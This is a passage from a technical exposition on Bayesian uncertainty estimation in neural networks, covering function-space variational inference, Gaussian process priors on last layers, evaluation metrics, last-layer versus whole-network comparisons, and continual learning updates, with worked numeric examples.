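Burt and colleagues prove the same for nonlinear networks with k random weights, using k + 1 inputs. The network's possible outputs at those inputs form a surface of at most k dimensions, which has zero volume in a space of k + 1 dimensions. The result covers ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks, and the divergence is infinite in the other direction too. They also show that two ReLU networks with one hidden layer but different widths have infinite divergence from each other if their weights have densities.

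The objective is then minus infinity for every q, so it can't be used to distinguish good approximations from bad ones. An approximation can still be good, however. Burt and colleagues point out that models with finitely many random features approximate Gaussian processes well.

An implementer may never encounter the infinite divergence, because with 512 features and 100 measurement points the penalty is finite. But the penalty grows as points are added, so the number of points becomes a hidden setting for the strength of the prior. Including all the training inputs would preserve the lower bound, but it makes the penalty infinite once they outnumber the features. Sun and colleagues reported training instabilities and dealt with them by adding noise to the function values. In *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, Cinquin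 and Bamler (2024) attribute these instabilities to the infinite divergence.

### The same network for prior and posterior

One way to keep the KL divergence over functions finite is to give up the Gaussian process prior. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, use the same network architecture for the prior and the approximate posterior, and derive the prior over functions from a Gaussian over the network's weights. The KL over functions is at most the KL over weights, so it is finite whenever the KL over weights is.

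To compute the divergence, they linearise the network around the mean weights of each distribution, which makes the function values Gaussian at any measurement points. They then draw several sets of points and use the largest divergence across these sets as a rough estimate of the supremum. To save computation, they draw one sample of the hidden weights and calculate the covariance from the final layer only, which gives it the same form as in a Bayesian last layer.

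With frozen features, the linearisation is exact, and with enough measurement points the method is equivalent to variational inference over w. With trainable hidden layers, the prior and the posterior generally have different features because they are linearised around different weights. The inequality then no longer applies to the approximated divergence, which can again become infinite with enough points. Cinquin and Bamler report stability problems in this method, which they attribute to numerical errors.

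They also object that the prior is still over weights, so a builder can't specify the function's smoothness or period. But Rudner and colleagues do choose the prior to give high predictive uncertainty at the measurement points, and this choice strongly affects their results.

### A regularised divergence

Cinquin and Bamler keep the Gaussian process prior and change the divergence. They add γM to every diagonal entry of both covariance matrices, then apply the usual KL formula for Gaussians. Here M is the number of measurement points and γ is a small positive number. The result is finite for any pair of Gaussian processes that satisfy mild conditions. As M grows, the estimate approaches a fixed value, with an error of order 1/√M. They use γ = 10⁻¹⁰ and find that larger values weaken the influence of the prior.

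The objective no longer comes from a lower bound on log p(y). It rewards fit and penalises distance from the prior, but its optimum need not be the member of the family closest to the exact posterior.

On 11 regression data sets, the method had an average rank of 1.5 among six neural network methods, compared with 2.0 for the method of Sun and colleagues and 2.7 for that of Rudner and colleagues. A separate test used 20 velocity measurements from buoys in the Gulf of Mexico and a kernel based on the physics of fluids. The method's average log probability on test data was −6.6, far better than the −22.7 of Rudner and colleagues' method but worse than the −0.5 of an ordinary Gaussian process with the same kernel. With a kernel this good and a data set this small, there is little reason to use a neural network.

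### What a Gaussian process prior does to frozen features

For a last layer with frozen features, the infinite part of the divergence turns out to be harmless. Suppose q(w) has mean m and covariance S, and Z contains M ≥ D points whose features span all D directions. If j = γM is small, the log determinant in the KL formula contributes

−½(M − D) log j − ½ log det S

plus terms that don't depend on q. The first part goes to infinity as j shrinks, but it is the same for every q and so has no effect on which q is best. Collecting the remaining terms gives, up to a constant, the KL divergence from q(w) to a Gaussian weight prior with mean zero and precision matrix

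P = Φ_ZᵀK_Z⁻¹Φ_Z

where K_Z is the Gaussian process kernel at the measurement points. A builder can therefore replace I/σ_w² with P in the exact regression formulas and skip the variational fit.

*FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) arrives at the same matrix without using a KL divergence. It replaces weight decay with the penalty ½f_ZᵀK_Z⁻¹f_Z, which is large for functions that are improbable under the Gaussian process, then linearises the trained network and applies the Laplace approximation. For a last layer, f_Z = Φ_Z w, so the penalty is ½wᵀPw. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues describe the resulting prior as the Gaussian process projected onto the functions that the features can express, which gives no probability to any other function. *laplax Laplace Approximations with JAX* (Weber, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library that includes this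 method and also supports Laplace approximations restricted to the last layer.

In the two-point example with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2) and measurement points 0, 1 and 2, the intercept has prior variance 1.00, the slope has prior variance 0.43, and their covariance is −0.43.

| Model | Mean of f(2) | Variance of f(2) | Variance of f(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, prior N(0, I) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 56 |
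| Last layer, projected prior | 0.71 | 0.79 | 28 |
| Gaussian process | 0.60 | 0.81 | 1.0 |

The projected prior brings the last layer close to the Gaussian process at x = 2, a measurement point, but at x = 10, far from every measurement point, the last layer still behaves like a straight line with an uncertain slope.

At the measurement points, the projected prior can have no more variance than the Gaussian process, and keeps only D of the M independent directions in which the Gaussian process varies. A rough kernel spreads its variance over many directions, so a small network loses most of that variance. This may explain why Cinquin and Bamler saw the uncertainty of small ReLU networks collapse under a rough prior.

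They also found that small ReLU networks underfitted under smooth priors. The single feature |x|, which is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows one reason. With the same smooth kernel and measurement points −h, 0 and h, the prior precision of its weight is 5 at h = 1 and 202 at h = 0.1, and it grows roughly as 2/h² as h shrinks further. This kernel rules out functions with a kink, and the kink is easier to detect when the points are closer together, so the prior pushes the weight toward zero. Under the rough kernel exp(−|x − x′|), the precision stays below 7/3 for any number of points between −1 and 1. Smooth kernels therefore work better with smooth activations such as tanh, as Cinquin and Bamler found in their experiments.

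### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. For two Gaussians over a single number, its square is (m₁ − m₂)² + (s₁ − s₂)², where m₁ and m₂ are the means and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations. The distance stays finite when one standard deviation is zero, and a similar formula holds for Gaussian distributions over functions. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (Wild, Hu and Sejdinovic, 2022) uses it in place of the KL divergence.

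The substitution changes how uncertainty shrinks with data. Suppose a function value has prior N(0, 1), and we observe it N times with noise variance 1 and get 0 each time. The exact posterior variance is 1/(N + 1), but minimising the expected negative log likelihood plus the Wasserstein distance gives 1/N². With ten observations, that is 0.01 rather than 0.09, so the standard deviation is about a third of the exact value. The distance also depends on the units, so measuring outcomes in centimetres instead of metres makes the penalty 100 times as large without changing the relative fit of different functions.

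Wild and colleagues estimate the distance at the training inputs, so the penalty does not act directly on the function elsewhere. Uncertainty away from the data depends on the form they give q. Its mean is a neural network, and its covariance comes from a Gaussian process with inducing points. Far from those points, the covariance returns to that of the prior.

This combination gave the best test log probability on four of nine regression data sets. The results on images were mixed. A common score for detecting unfamiliar images is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50%. With training on Fashion-MNIST and testing on MNIST digits, the method scored 95.9%, compared with 86.4% for an ordinary network. With training on CIFAR-10 and testing on photographs of house numbers (the SVHN data set), it scored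 61.8%, compared with 80.9% for the ordinary network, although it classified CIFAR-10 images more accurately than that network did.

### The trained network as a fixed mean

Someone who already has a good network can keep its output as the mean and fit only the covariance. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Bayesian Deep Learning* proposes a fixed-mean Gaussian process that does this without changing the network's parameters.

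With Gaussian noise, it is easy to see why the two can be separated. If q has mean m(x) and variance r(x), the expected log likelihood of an outcome is, apart from a term in σ² alone,

−[(y − m(x))² + r(x)]/(2σ²)

No term multiplies m(x) by r(x), so we can fit r while holding m fixed. The residuals affect r only through the estimate of σ², which should come from held-out outcomes because the network may have memorised its training data.

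The kernel doesn't have to use the last layer's features, so it can distinguish two inputs that the hidden layers map to the same φ(x), which no distribution over w can do. But the mean and the error bar may then come from incompatible assumptions. In the two-point example, the last layer predicts 6.8 at x = 10, with a standard deviation of 7.5. If we keep that mean but take the covariance from a Gaussian process with prior variance 1, the prediction is 6.8 with a standard deviation of 1, even though 6.8 is almost seven standard deviations from zero under that process's prior.

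### Output heads that repel each other

Another approach represents the posterior by a small set of functions and needs no density or KL penalty. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) puts ten linear output layers, or heads, on one trained network and uses the heads' disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. With 640 features and ten classes, the heads have 64,100 parameters in total.

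The training rule comes from D'Angelo and Fortuin's 2021 work on repulsive ensembles of whole networks. Head i moves in the direction

∇ log p(wᵢ | y) − Σⱼ ∇k(wᵢ, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ)

where the gradients are with respect to wᵢ. The first term improves the fit. The similarity k is large when two heads are close together, so the second term pushes them apart. With infinitely many heads and a suitable k, the set converges to the posterior. With ten heads there is no such guarantee, and the amount of disagreement depends partly on k.

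One can calculate the similarity from the weights or from the heads' predictions at chosen inputs, which then serve as measurement points. For a single output, the squared distance between two heads' predictions at Z is

(wᵢ − wⱼ)ᵀΦ_ZᵀΦ_Z(wᵢ − wⱼ)

so repulsion between functions is repulsion between weights with a different measure of distance, one that emphasises the directions that matter at Z. The experiments of Steger and colleagues show how much depends on that choice. They trained a network on CIFAR-100, froze it, and measured the AUROC on three sets of unfamiliar images: scenes (Places365), textures and house numbers.

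| Method | Scenes | Textures | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads, no repulsion | 78.8% | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Repulsion between weights | 78.8% | 85.7% | 85.9% |
| Repulsion at training images | 57.7% | 51.5% | 45.8% |
| Repulsion at Tiny ImageNet images | 82.4% | 90.4% | 94.3% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 80.0% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| Five separate networks | 77.7% | 83.9% | 82.3% |

Repulsion between weights made almost no difference. Repulsion at training images made the heads' predictions differ on familiar inputs, and the network's uncertainty became lower on house numbers than on images like those it was trained on. Repulsion at unlabelled photographs from Tiny ImageNet gave better results than five separate networks on all three sets. The five networks were more accurate on CIFAR-100, however (83.3% against 80.5%).

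The gain comes from extra information about which images count as unfamiliar. Steger and colleagues also tried shuffling patches of the training images, which needs no extra data. On CIFAR-100, one version raised the score for scenes from 78.8% to 81.3%, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered the score for house numbers from 92.6% to 77.9%.

### Choosing the measurement points

For inputs with few dimensions, a reasonable default is to mix training inputs with uniform draws from the range where the model will make predictions. The range should extend as far as the builder wants the prior to apply, because the last layer in the example reverted to its own behaviour outside that range.

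Uniform draws don't work as measurement points for photographs, because almost all such draws are noise. The usual substitute is a related set of unlabelled images. When Rudner and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, using random single-colour images as measurement points gave an AUROC of 94.8% for detecting house numbers as unfamiliar, barely above the ordinary network's 94.7%. Using images from CIFAR-100 gave 98.1%. In Cinquin and Bamler's experiment on Fashion-MNIST, replacing random measurement points with images of Japanese characters raised the accuracy of detecting unfamiliar images from 85.3% to 99.7%. It also raised the calibration error on familiar images from 0.020 to 0.042, so both detection and calibration are worth checking.

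A high detection score is weak evidence if the test images resemble the measurement points. A fair test needs unfamiliar images of a kind that wasn't used to choose the measurement points or for any tuning. In a comparison, the other methods should have access to the same unlabelled images.

Several symptoms point to a bad choice:

- **The objective exceeds log p(y).** For regression on frozen features with a Gaussian weight prior, log p(y) is known exactly, and a higher objective means that the measurement points miss part of the prior.
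- **The epistemic variance is higher at training inputs than at unfamiliar ones.** Repulsion at training images caused this in the experiment on CIFAR-100.
- **The error bars change when a new random draw replaces the measurement points.** The set is then too small, or it leaves out part of the region where predictions matter.
- **The error bars keep shrinking as the points become denser.** With a Gaussian process prior, this suggests that the features are too rough for the kernel, as with |x| and the squared exponential. Comparing P for M and 2M points shows which weights the prior is forcing to zero, and takes no retraining if the features are frozen.

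## Testing the uncertainty estimates

A test set lets us measure the error in a model's predictions, but it doesn't include correct uncertainty values to compare with the model's estimates. Every measure of the quality of those estimates is therefore indirect, and each can improve for reasons unrelated to epistemic uncertainty.

### Four measures and what they can hide

The negative log-likelihood is minus the log of the probability, or probability density, that the model gave to the observed outcome, averaged over test points. For a Gaussian prediction with mean m and total variance v, an outcome y contributes

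½ log(2πv) + (y − m)²/(2v).

The first term penalises error bars that are wider than necessary, and the second penalises errors that are large relative to the error bars. Gillis and Trappenberg recommend this score as a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution.

However, v includes the noise variance, which can hide errors in the epistemic variance. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 0.5 for f(x) and 2 for the noise, a model that leaves out the epistemic variance loses only 0.0009 nats per test point on average. Even if the errors at different test points were independent, this loss would reach two standard errors only with about 9,000 points. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the loss would be 10.9 nats per point. The score also depends on units. Multiplying all the outcomes by 10 adds 2.3 nats per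 point, so scores from papers that scale their outcomes differently are not comparable.

Expected calibration error is used mainly for classifiers. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The result depends on the choice of bins. A classifier that always gives each of ten equally common classes a probability of 10% has no calibration error, but its predictions are useless. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a model is 80% confident on each of 100 images, and is right on all 50 taken by day and 30 of the 50 taken by night. Its calibration error is zero, although it is underconfident by day and overconfident by night. Gillis and Trappenberg add that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts how a model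 behaves when the data change.

The AUROC for detecting unfamiliar inputs depends only on how the model ranks inputs by uncertainty. A model whose standard deviations are all ten times too small can still have a perfect score. The ranking depends on the measure of uncertainty, so two papers can report different AUROCs for the same posterior. The entropy of the averaged class probabilities is high for an ambiguous but familiar image as well as for an unfamiliar one. Mutual information is that entropy minus the average entropy of the predictions from individual posterior draws, so it measures only how much the draws disagree.

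Regret is the total reward a program misses over a run by not always taking the best action. Many programs choose by Thompson sampling, which draws a reward for each action from the posterior and takes the action with the highest draw. Suppose action A is known to give a reward of 1, while the model predicts 0.5 for action B, whose true reward is 1.5. If the standard deviation for B is 0.5, the program tries B about once in six rounds. If it is 0.2, the program tries B about once in 160 rounds and misses 0.5 of reward in each of the others. Measuring regret can therefore help detect overconfidence that hardly affects the other measures. But regret alone can't explain why one program does better than another, because better features and a wider prior can both lead a program to try B sooner.

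Multiplying every predicted variance by 10 leaves the AUROC unchanged if the variance is the uncertainty score. It generally changes the other three measures.

### Changing one thing at a time

Two methods can differ in features, prior scale, approximation and space of inference all at once. To find out which factor causes a difference in results, a builder can start from one method and change one factor at a time. The table shows this for the two-point example, with training inputs 0 and 1 and σ² = 1.

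| Change to the starting model | Variance of f(2) |
|---|---|
| None: features (1, x), σ_w² = 1, exact posterior over weights | 2.00 |
| Compute the posterior over function values | 2.00 |
| Use the best mean-field Gaussian | 2.33 |
| Raise σ_w² to 4 | 3.45 |
| Replace the feature x with x² | 8.40 |

The space of inference is the easiest part to check, because exact inference over output weights and exact inference over function values must give the same predictions. If the predictions differ by more than rounding error, there is a bug or an unnoticed approximation. An approximate posterior can be compared with the exact one in regression on frozen features. In classification, it can be compared with a long sampling run over the output weights of a small problem.

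Both methods should be tuned over the same wide range of prior scales σ_w², using the same validation data, because a value that suits one method can be far too small for the other. Plotting each method's score against σ_w² is more informative than reporting only the best value. If one curve is the other shifted sideways, the methods differ only in scale.

Features need a separate test because the training data may not show which are better. In the example, x and x² are equal at both training inputs, so the two models have the same marginal likelihood, yet the variance of f(2) is four times as large under one as under the other. When a method trains its features and posterior together, the features can be tested by keeping the trained hidden layers and replacing the trained posterior with the exact one. If the method's advantage remains, it came from the features.

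These effects are not additive. Switching to the mean-field Gaussian raises the variance by 0.33 when σ_w² = 1 but by only 0.20 when σ_w² = 4. It is therefore worth making the changes in more than one order and repeating the comparison on several trained networks.

In decision tasks, two methods that choose different actions collect different data, and if the network keeps training, they soon have different features too. Computing both posteriors from the same recorded run and the same trained network avoids both differences.

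### The kernels of the last layer and the whole network

The most direct test of whether a last layer is enough compares it with the linearised network, whose features g(x) are the derivatives of the output with respect to all the weights. With an independent prior of variance σ_w² on every weight, the linearised model has the kernel

σ_w² g(x)ᵀg(x′).

Without the factor σ_w², this is the neural tangent kernel. Since g(x) includes φ(x), the kernel is the sum of the last layer's kernel and a contribution from the earlier layers.

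An example is the small network f(x) = w₁ + w₂vx, where v is a hidden weight and training ended at v = 1 and w₂ = 2. The derivatives with respect to w₁, w₂ and v are 1, x and 2x. With σ_w² = 1, the last layer's kernel is 1 + xx′ and the whole network's is 1 + 5xx′. In the whole-network kernel, most of the prior variance of the slope comes from the hidden weight, and the amount depends on the trained value of w₂.

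Two papers from the same 2026 conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, disagree on whether the extra part matters.

### Evidence that the last layer is enough

In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Joseph Wilson and three colleagues first compare the kernels mathematically. They use random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of very large random matrices, to calculate the negative log marginal likelihood per data point. Their network has random, untrained weights, and its layer widths grow to infinity in fixed proportion to the number of data points.

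When the network is very wide relative to the number of data points, σ² is below 1, and each kernel has its own best prior variance, both kernels reach the same lower bound, ½(1 + log 2π) ≈ 1.42. The theorem's outcomes have variance 1, so each kernel's best prior variance makes the variance of f(x) plus the noise variance equal to 1. For the last layer, this gives σ_w² = 1 − σ². The whole network's kernel is larger than the last layer's at a single input, so its best prior variance is smaller by the same factor. The theorem therefore compares the kernels after correcting for their difference in scale.

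It finds one disadvantage for the last layer. When data points far outnumber features, the last layer's score tends to

½(1/σ² + log σ² + log 2π)

which is 4.77 at σ² = 0.1, whereas the whole network can still reach 1.42. This matters less than it seems to, because the theorem's outcomes are random numbers unrelated to the inputs. A few features cannot fit them, so the model has to treat them as noise, and a noise variance of 0.1 is too small for outcomes of variance 1. At σ² = 1, the formula gives 1.42 for the last layer too. A builder who tunes σ² would remove the disadvantage.

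The paper also reports that after training, the last layer's score becomes better than the whole network's. This is weak evidence, because the calculation uses the trained network's output as the prior mean. Once the network fits its training data, the residuals are almost zero, so a kernel with less variance scores better, even if it has no variance at all. When both kernels use the same σ_w², the last layer's kernel always has less variance.

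The program draws from the posterior by adding random noise to the trained weights, then running gradient descent to fit the training data again. Weight directions that the data don't determine keep their random values, and the differences between runs are used to estimate the uncertainty. The table gives AUROCs for separating the network's correct predictions from its errors, and for separating correctly classified images from unfamiliar ones. The uncertainty score is the variance of the predicted class's probability.

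| Network and task | Whole network | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, errors | 0.906 | 0.922 |
| ResNet50 on CIFAR-10, unfamiliar images | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, errors | 0.770 | 0.826 |
| ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, unfamiliar images | 0.792 | 0.838 |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet, errors | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet, unfamiliar images | 0.796 | 0.773 |
| GPT-2 on IMDB film reviews, errors | 0.842 | 0.823 |

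Neither model is consistently better. On CIFAR-10, the last layer took 34 seconds and the whole network took 7.6 minutes. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, the last layer took 0.26 hours and used 21 gigabytes of memory, while the whole network took 2.55 hours and used 71 gigabytes.

Over five runs, the GPT-2 scores have standard deviations of 0.025 for the last layer and 0.015 for the whole network, so the difference in scores is within error. But five runs are too few to show that the models are equally good. A rough 95% interval for the whole network's advantage runs from −0.01 to 0.05.

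The results also provide weak evidence in favour of the whole network. When mutual information is the uncertainty score, the whole network detects unfamiliar images better than the last layer in seven of the eight combinations of network and data set. The advantage is about 5% for two small networks, 3% in another case and at most 1% in the other four. In the eighth combination, which uses ImageNet, the last layer does better by 2.6%.

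In regression, the last layer had the lower negative log-likelihood on seven of nine data sets, though most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The calibration errors were almost all 0.003 or less for both models, but little can be concluded from them because each model's prior scale was chosen to minimise calibration error on validation data.

The sampling method is limited to the posterior in the limit where σ² goes to zero, which affects the last layer in particular. In that limit, a last layer with linearly independent features and at least as many data points as features has no uncertainty, just as two exact observations fix a straight line everywhere. The last layer's uncertainty in the experiments therefore comes from directions in which the features vary so little that a short run of gradient descent hardly changes the weights. The length of the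 run and the learning rate play the role of σ² in the exact formula, and they differed between the two models on several data sets.

### Evidence that the last layer is too certain

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues correct the last layer's prior for the contribution of the earlier layers in three steps:

1. For each training input, compute the derivatives of the output with respect to the earlier weights. A random projection shortens these vectors so that they fit in memory.
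2. Find the matrix B for which Bφ(x) is the best least-squares prediction of these derivatives.
3. Compute the variance of a last layer whose weights have prior covariance I + BᵀB instead of I.

The trained network still gives the mean prediction, but the posterior precision matrix is now (I + BᵀB)⁻¹ + ΦᵀΦ/σ². Adding BᵀB to the prior covariance cannot increase the prior precision, so it cannot decrease the posterior variance, which proves the theorem.

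The proof works for any matrix B, even a random one, so it does not show that the extra variance is the right amount or in the right place. The corrected variance also depends on x only through φ(x), so the method still cannot distinguish two inputs with the same features, although the whole network's kernel sometimes can.

In the tiny network above, the derivative with respect to the hidden weight is twice the feature x, so the correction reproduces the whole network's kernel. The table compares the correction with a plain last layer whose σ_w² gives the same variance at x = 2. The training inputs are again 0 and 1, with σ² = 1.

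| Prior covariance of the output weights | Variance of f(0) | Variance of f(1) | Variance of f(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.00 |
| 4.4 I | 0.71 | 0.84 | 3.54 |
| I + BᵀB | 0.46 | 0.85 | 3.54 |

Raising σ_w² has much the same effect as the correction at x = 1 and x = 2, but it also widens the error bar at x = 0, where the hidden weight has no influence. The correction thus changes both the size and shape of the prior, and a fair test should separate the two effects.

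In larger networks the correction is only approximate. A good approximation with few features requires a small number of directions to account for most of the neural tangent kernel, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues show that this is true on their training data. They acknowledge that this does not prove that the last layer's features cover those directions.

The most striking results come from the wheel bandit, a decision task with five actions. Each round presents a random point in a disk, and the best action gives a high reward only in a small region. Higher values of a parameter δ make the high reward harder to find. The program uses Thompson sampling, and the table gives its regret, apparently as a percentage of the regret of a program that acts at random. The table also includes results for regression and for telling white wines from the red wines used in training.

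| Measure | Plain last layer | Corrected last layer | Variational last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, δ = 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Regret, δ = 0.99 | 55.8 | 21.8 | 24.4 |
| Negative log-likelihood, Concrete | 3.39 | 3.10 | 3.19 |
| Negative log-likelihood, Energy | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| AUROC, white wines | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The correction cuts regret by about 60% at both levels of difficulty, far more than variation between runs could explain. In regression, the plain and corrected methods predict the mean with the same trained network, so the improvement there must come from the variances.

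The gain on the Boston housing data is less certain than some of the others because two sets of results disagree. In the main comparison, the corrected method has a negative log-likelihood of 2.61, or 2.62 when it uses 40% of the data, against 2.78 for the plain last layer. In a separate test with 30% to 90% of the data, the corrected method scores between 2.79 and 2.83, no better than the plain last layer. The two sets of results agree for Concrete and Energy. On CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.88 to 0.91, with a standard error of 0.02, and lowered the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.029.

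### Can both results be right?

The prior scale is the most likely reason for the disagreement. *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* tunes the scale separately for each model, both in its regression experiments and for the log probability of image labels. In a simple regression demonstration, it sets the prior variance by hand to 200 for the whole network and 2,000 for the last layer. A last layer that is ten times too certain at a shared prior variance can look good after this adjustment. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues give the plain last layer a prior variance of 1 and report no tuning of it. They do tune σ² in regression, choosing it from the validation error or a small grid, but σ² adds the same amount to the predictive variance at every input, so it cannot replace uncertainty that is missing only far from the data.

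In the experiments with a separate scale for each model, the posterior is noise-free, so the tuned epistemic variance also has to cover the noise in the outcomes. A good regression score then shows that the total error bars are about right, but not that the epistemic variance is correct.

Changing σ_w² while σ² stays fixed can change AUROC, because it can change how the model ranks inputs by variance. AUROC depends only on this ranking, which stays the same if the builder multiplies σ_w² and σ² by the same factor, or if there is no noise. Suppose a familiar input has a feature of 10 in a direction where the data contribute a precision of 50, and an unfamiliar input has a feature of 1 in a direction that the data do not cover. With σ_w² = 1, their variances are 100/51 ≈ 1.96 and 1, so the unfamiliar input wrongly gets the lower variance. With σ_w² = 10, the variances are 2.00 and 10, and the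 ranking is correct.

Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues fixed the noise variance σ² at 0.1 on CIFAR-10, so a larger σ_w² might have improved the plain last layer's ranking there too. The noise-free experiments correspond to an extremely large ratio of σ_w² to σ², which favours inputs in directions the data do not cover, so the last layer in those experiments may have had an advantage that the plain last layer lacked on CIFAR-10.

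The number of data points per feature does not separate the two sets of results well. The bandit program collects up to 16,000 data points for a last hidden layer of 100 units, or up to 160 per feature, and the plain last layer does badly. ImageNet has about 626 per feature, and the last layer does about as well as the whole network.

The variational last layer is the clearest evidence that low regret doesn't require uncertainty about the earlier layers. Its regret of 0.46 at δ = 0.5 is about the same as the corrected method's 0.48, although it has single values for all its hidden weights. At δ = 0.99, the corrected method's regret is lower by 2.6, about one and a half standard errors. But the comparison doesn't show why the variational method does so much better than the plain last layer. The features, the posterior and the implementation may all differ, because Harrison and colleagues can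 train the variational method's features and posterior together, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues took its bandit results from Harrison and colleagues' paper instead of running the method in their own program. The implementation is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Harrison and colleagues report a regret of 1.10 for an ordinary neural linear model, close to the plain last layer's 1.20.

A plain last layer with a tuned σ_w² has not been tested on the same bandit. If its regret fell to about 0.5, the correction would mainly be a way to set the prior scale without tuning. If it stayed near 1.2, the shape of the correction would matter, and the case for including the earlier layers would be much stronger. Until someone runs this test, a builder should tune σ_w² first, which takes little computation on frozen features, and then try the correction with the same tuning.

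### Which comparisons concern weights and functions

The disagreement between the two papers has no bearing on the choice between inference over weights and inference over function values. Each linearised model is linear in its weights and has a Gaussian prior, so with Gaussian noise its exact predictions are the same either way.

| Comparison | What differs |
|---|---|
| Last layer and whole network | How many weights are uncertain |
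| Plain and corrected last layer | Prior covariance of the output weights |
| Plain and variational last layer on the bandit | Possibly features, posterior and implementation |
| Repelling output heads by weights or by predictions | Space in which the method measures distance |
| Functional variational inference and the exact posterior | Approximation made in function space |

Only the experiments in the last two rows, both from the previous section, test a choice that arises from working with functions. The features stay fixed in both. But the repulsion experiment doesn't isolate the effect of working with functions instead of weights, because its gain came from unlabelled images that the weight-based method did not use.

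## Learning further tasks with fixed features

Freezing a pretrained network and training only its output layer on successive tasks keeps each input's features φ(x) fixed, so a posterior over the output weights stored after one task still applies when the next begins. If each task has its own output weights, learning one task can't affect the others. But a classifier that has to recognise a growing list of classes usually has a single output layer for all of them, and training this layer on new data can worsen its fit to the old data.

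### The old posterior as the new prior

Call the old data A and the new data B. If the outcomes are independent once w is known, then

p(w | y_A, y_B) ∝ p(y_B | w) p(y_A | w) p(w) ∝ p(y_B | w) p(w | y_A)

so the posterior from the old data can serve as the prior for the new data. In regression with Gaussian noise, the update is a pair of sums. The posterior has precision matrix A and mean A⁻¹b, where b = Φᵀy/σ². Each new data point adds φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ/σ² to A and φ(x)y/σ² to b.

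The earlier two-point example ended with b = (3, 2) and a precision matrix A with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). A third data point then arrives, with y = 0 at x = −1. Its feature vector is (1, −1), so it adds a matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) to A and nothing to b. The new A has rows (4, 0) and (0, 3), so the intercept and slope have means 3/4 and 2/3, variances 1/4 and 1/3, and zero covariance. Batch training, which uses all the data at once, adds up the same terms and gives the same posterior, whatever order the data arrived in.

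Duran-Martin (2025), in *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning*, writes the update in terms of the prediction error:

μ_new = μ + Σφ(x)(y − φ(x)ᵀμ)/(φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x) + σ²)

where μ and Σ are the old mean and covariance. In the example, the old posterior predicts 0.2 at x = −1, with variance 1.4 for f(x). The error of −0.2 moves the weights by (−0.05, 0.067), which again gives (3/4, 2/3). This update takes time of order D² per data point.

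Storing the sums ΦᵀΦ, Φᵀy and yᵀy and the number of data points is better than storing the posterior, which depends on the values of σ² and σ_w² used to compute it. These quantities take D² + D + 2 numbers and make it possible to choose σ² and σ_w² again after every task by maximising the exact marginal likelihood of all the data so far.

*Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) uses the same recursion within a single task, updating each layer's Gaussian posterior one small batch at a time.

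All this assumes that one w fits every task. If the relation between features and outcomes changes, the exact posterior averages the old relation with the new one while becoming more certain. The Kalman filter, which Duran-Martin also describes, can handle gradual change by adding variance to w before each update, which gives recent data more influence. Without added variance or any other change in w between updates, the filter reduces to the recursion above.

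### How new data change old predictions

Many continual learning methods store less than the full posterior. The simplest keeps only the old weights w_A and penalises distance from them equally in all directions. It minimises

½‖Φ_B w − y_B‖² + ½λ‖w − w_A‖²

Hidekel and Raviv (2026), in *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank*, give a formula for the effect on the old predictions that one can evaluate before training on the new task. Let δ = w − w_A be the change in the weights and r_B = Φ_B w_A − y_B the old model's errors on the new data. Setting the gradient to zero gives

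(Φ_BᵀΦ_B + λI)δ = −Φ_Bᵀr_B

Since (Φ_BᵀΦ_B + λI)Φ_Bᵀ = Φ_Bᵀ(Φ_BΦ_Bᵀ + λI), the solution is

δ = −Φ_Bᵀ(K_BB + λI)⁻¹r_B

where K_BB = Φ_BΦ_Bᵀ. Multiplying by Φ_A turns the change in weights into the change in predictions at the old inputs:

Δf_A = −K_AB(K_BB + λI)⁻¹r_B

where K_AB = Φ_AΦ_Bᵀ. Old predictions change only where an old input's features overlap with those of the new data.

In the example, r_B = 0.2 and K_BB = 2. The old inputs 0 and 1 have features (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose dot products with (1, −1) are 1 and 0. With λ = 1, the formula gives changes of −0.2/3 ≈ −0.067 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1. Solving for the weights directly gives (0.733, 0.667), which lowers the prediction at x = 0 from 0.8 to 0.733, in agreement with the formula.

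The exact Bayesian update follows the same formula if K contains the old posterior's covariances, φ(x)ᵀA⁻¹φ(x′), and λ is the noise variance σ². The table compares the exact update with cruder penalties.

| Penalty on leaving the old weights | New weights | Change at x = 0 | Change at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old precision matrix (exact) | (0.750, 0.667) | −0.050 | +0.017 |
| Diagonal of that matrix | (0.764, 0.655) | −0.036 | +0.018 |
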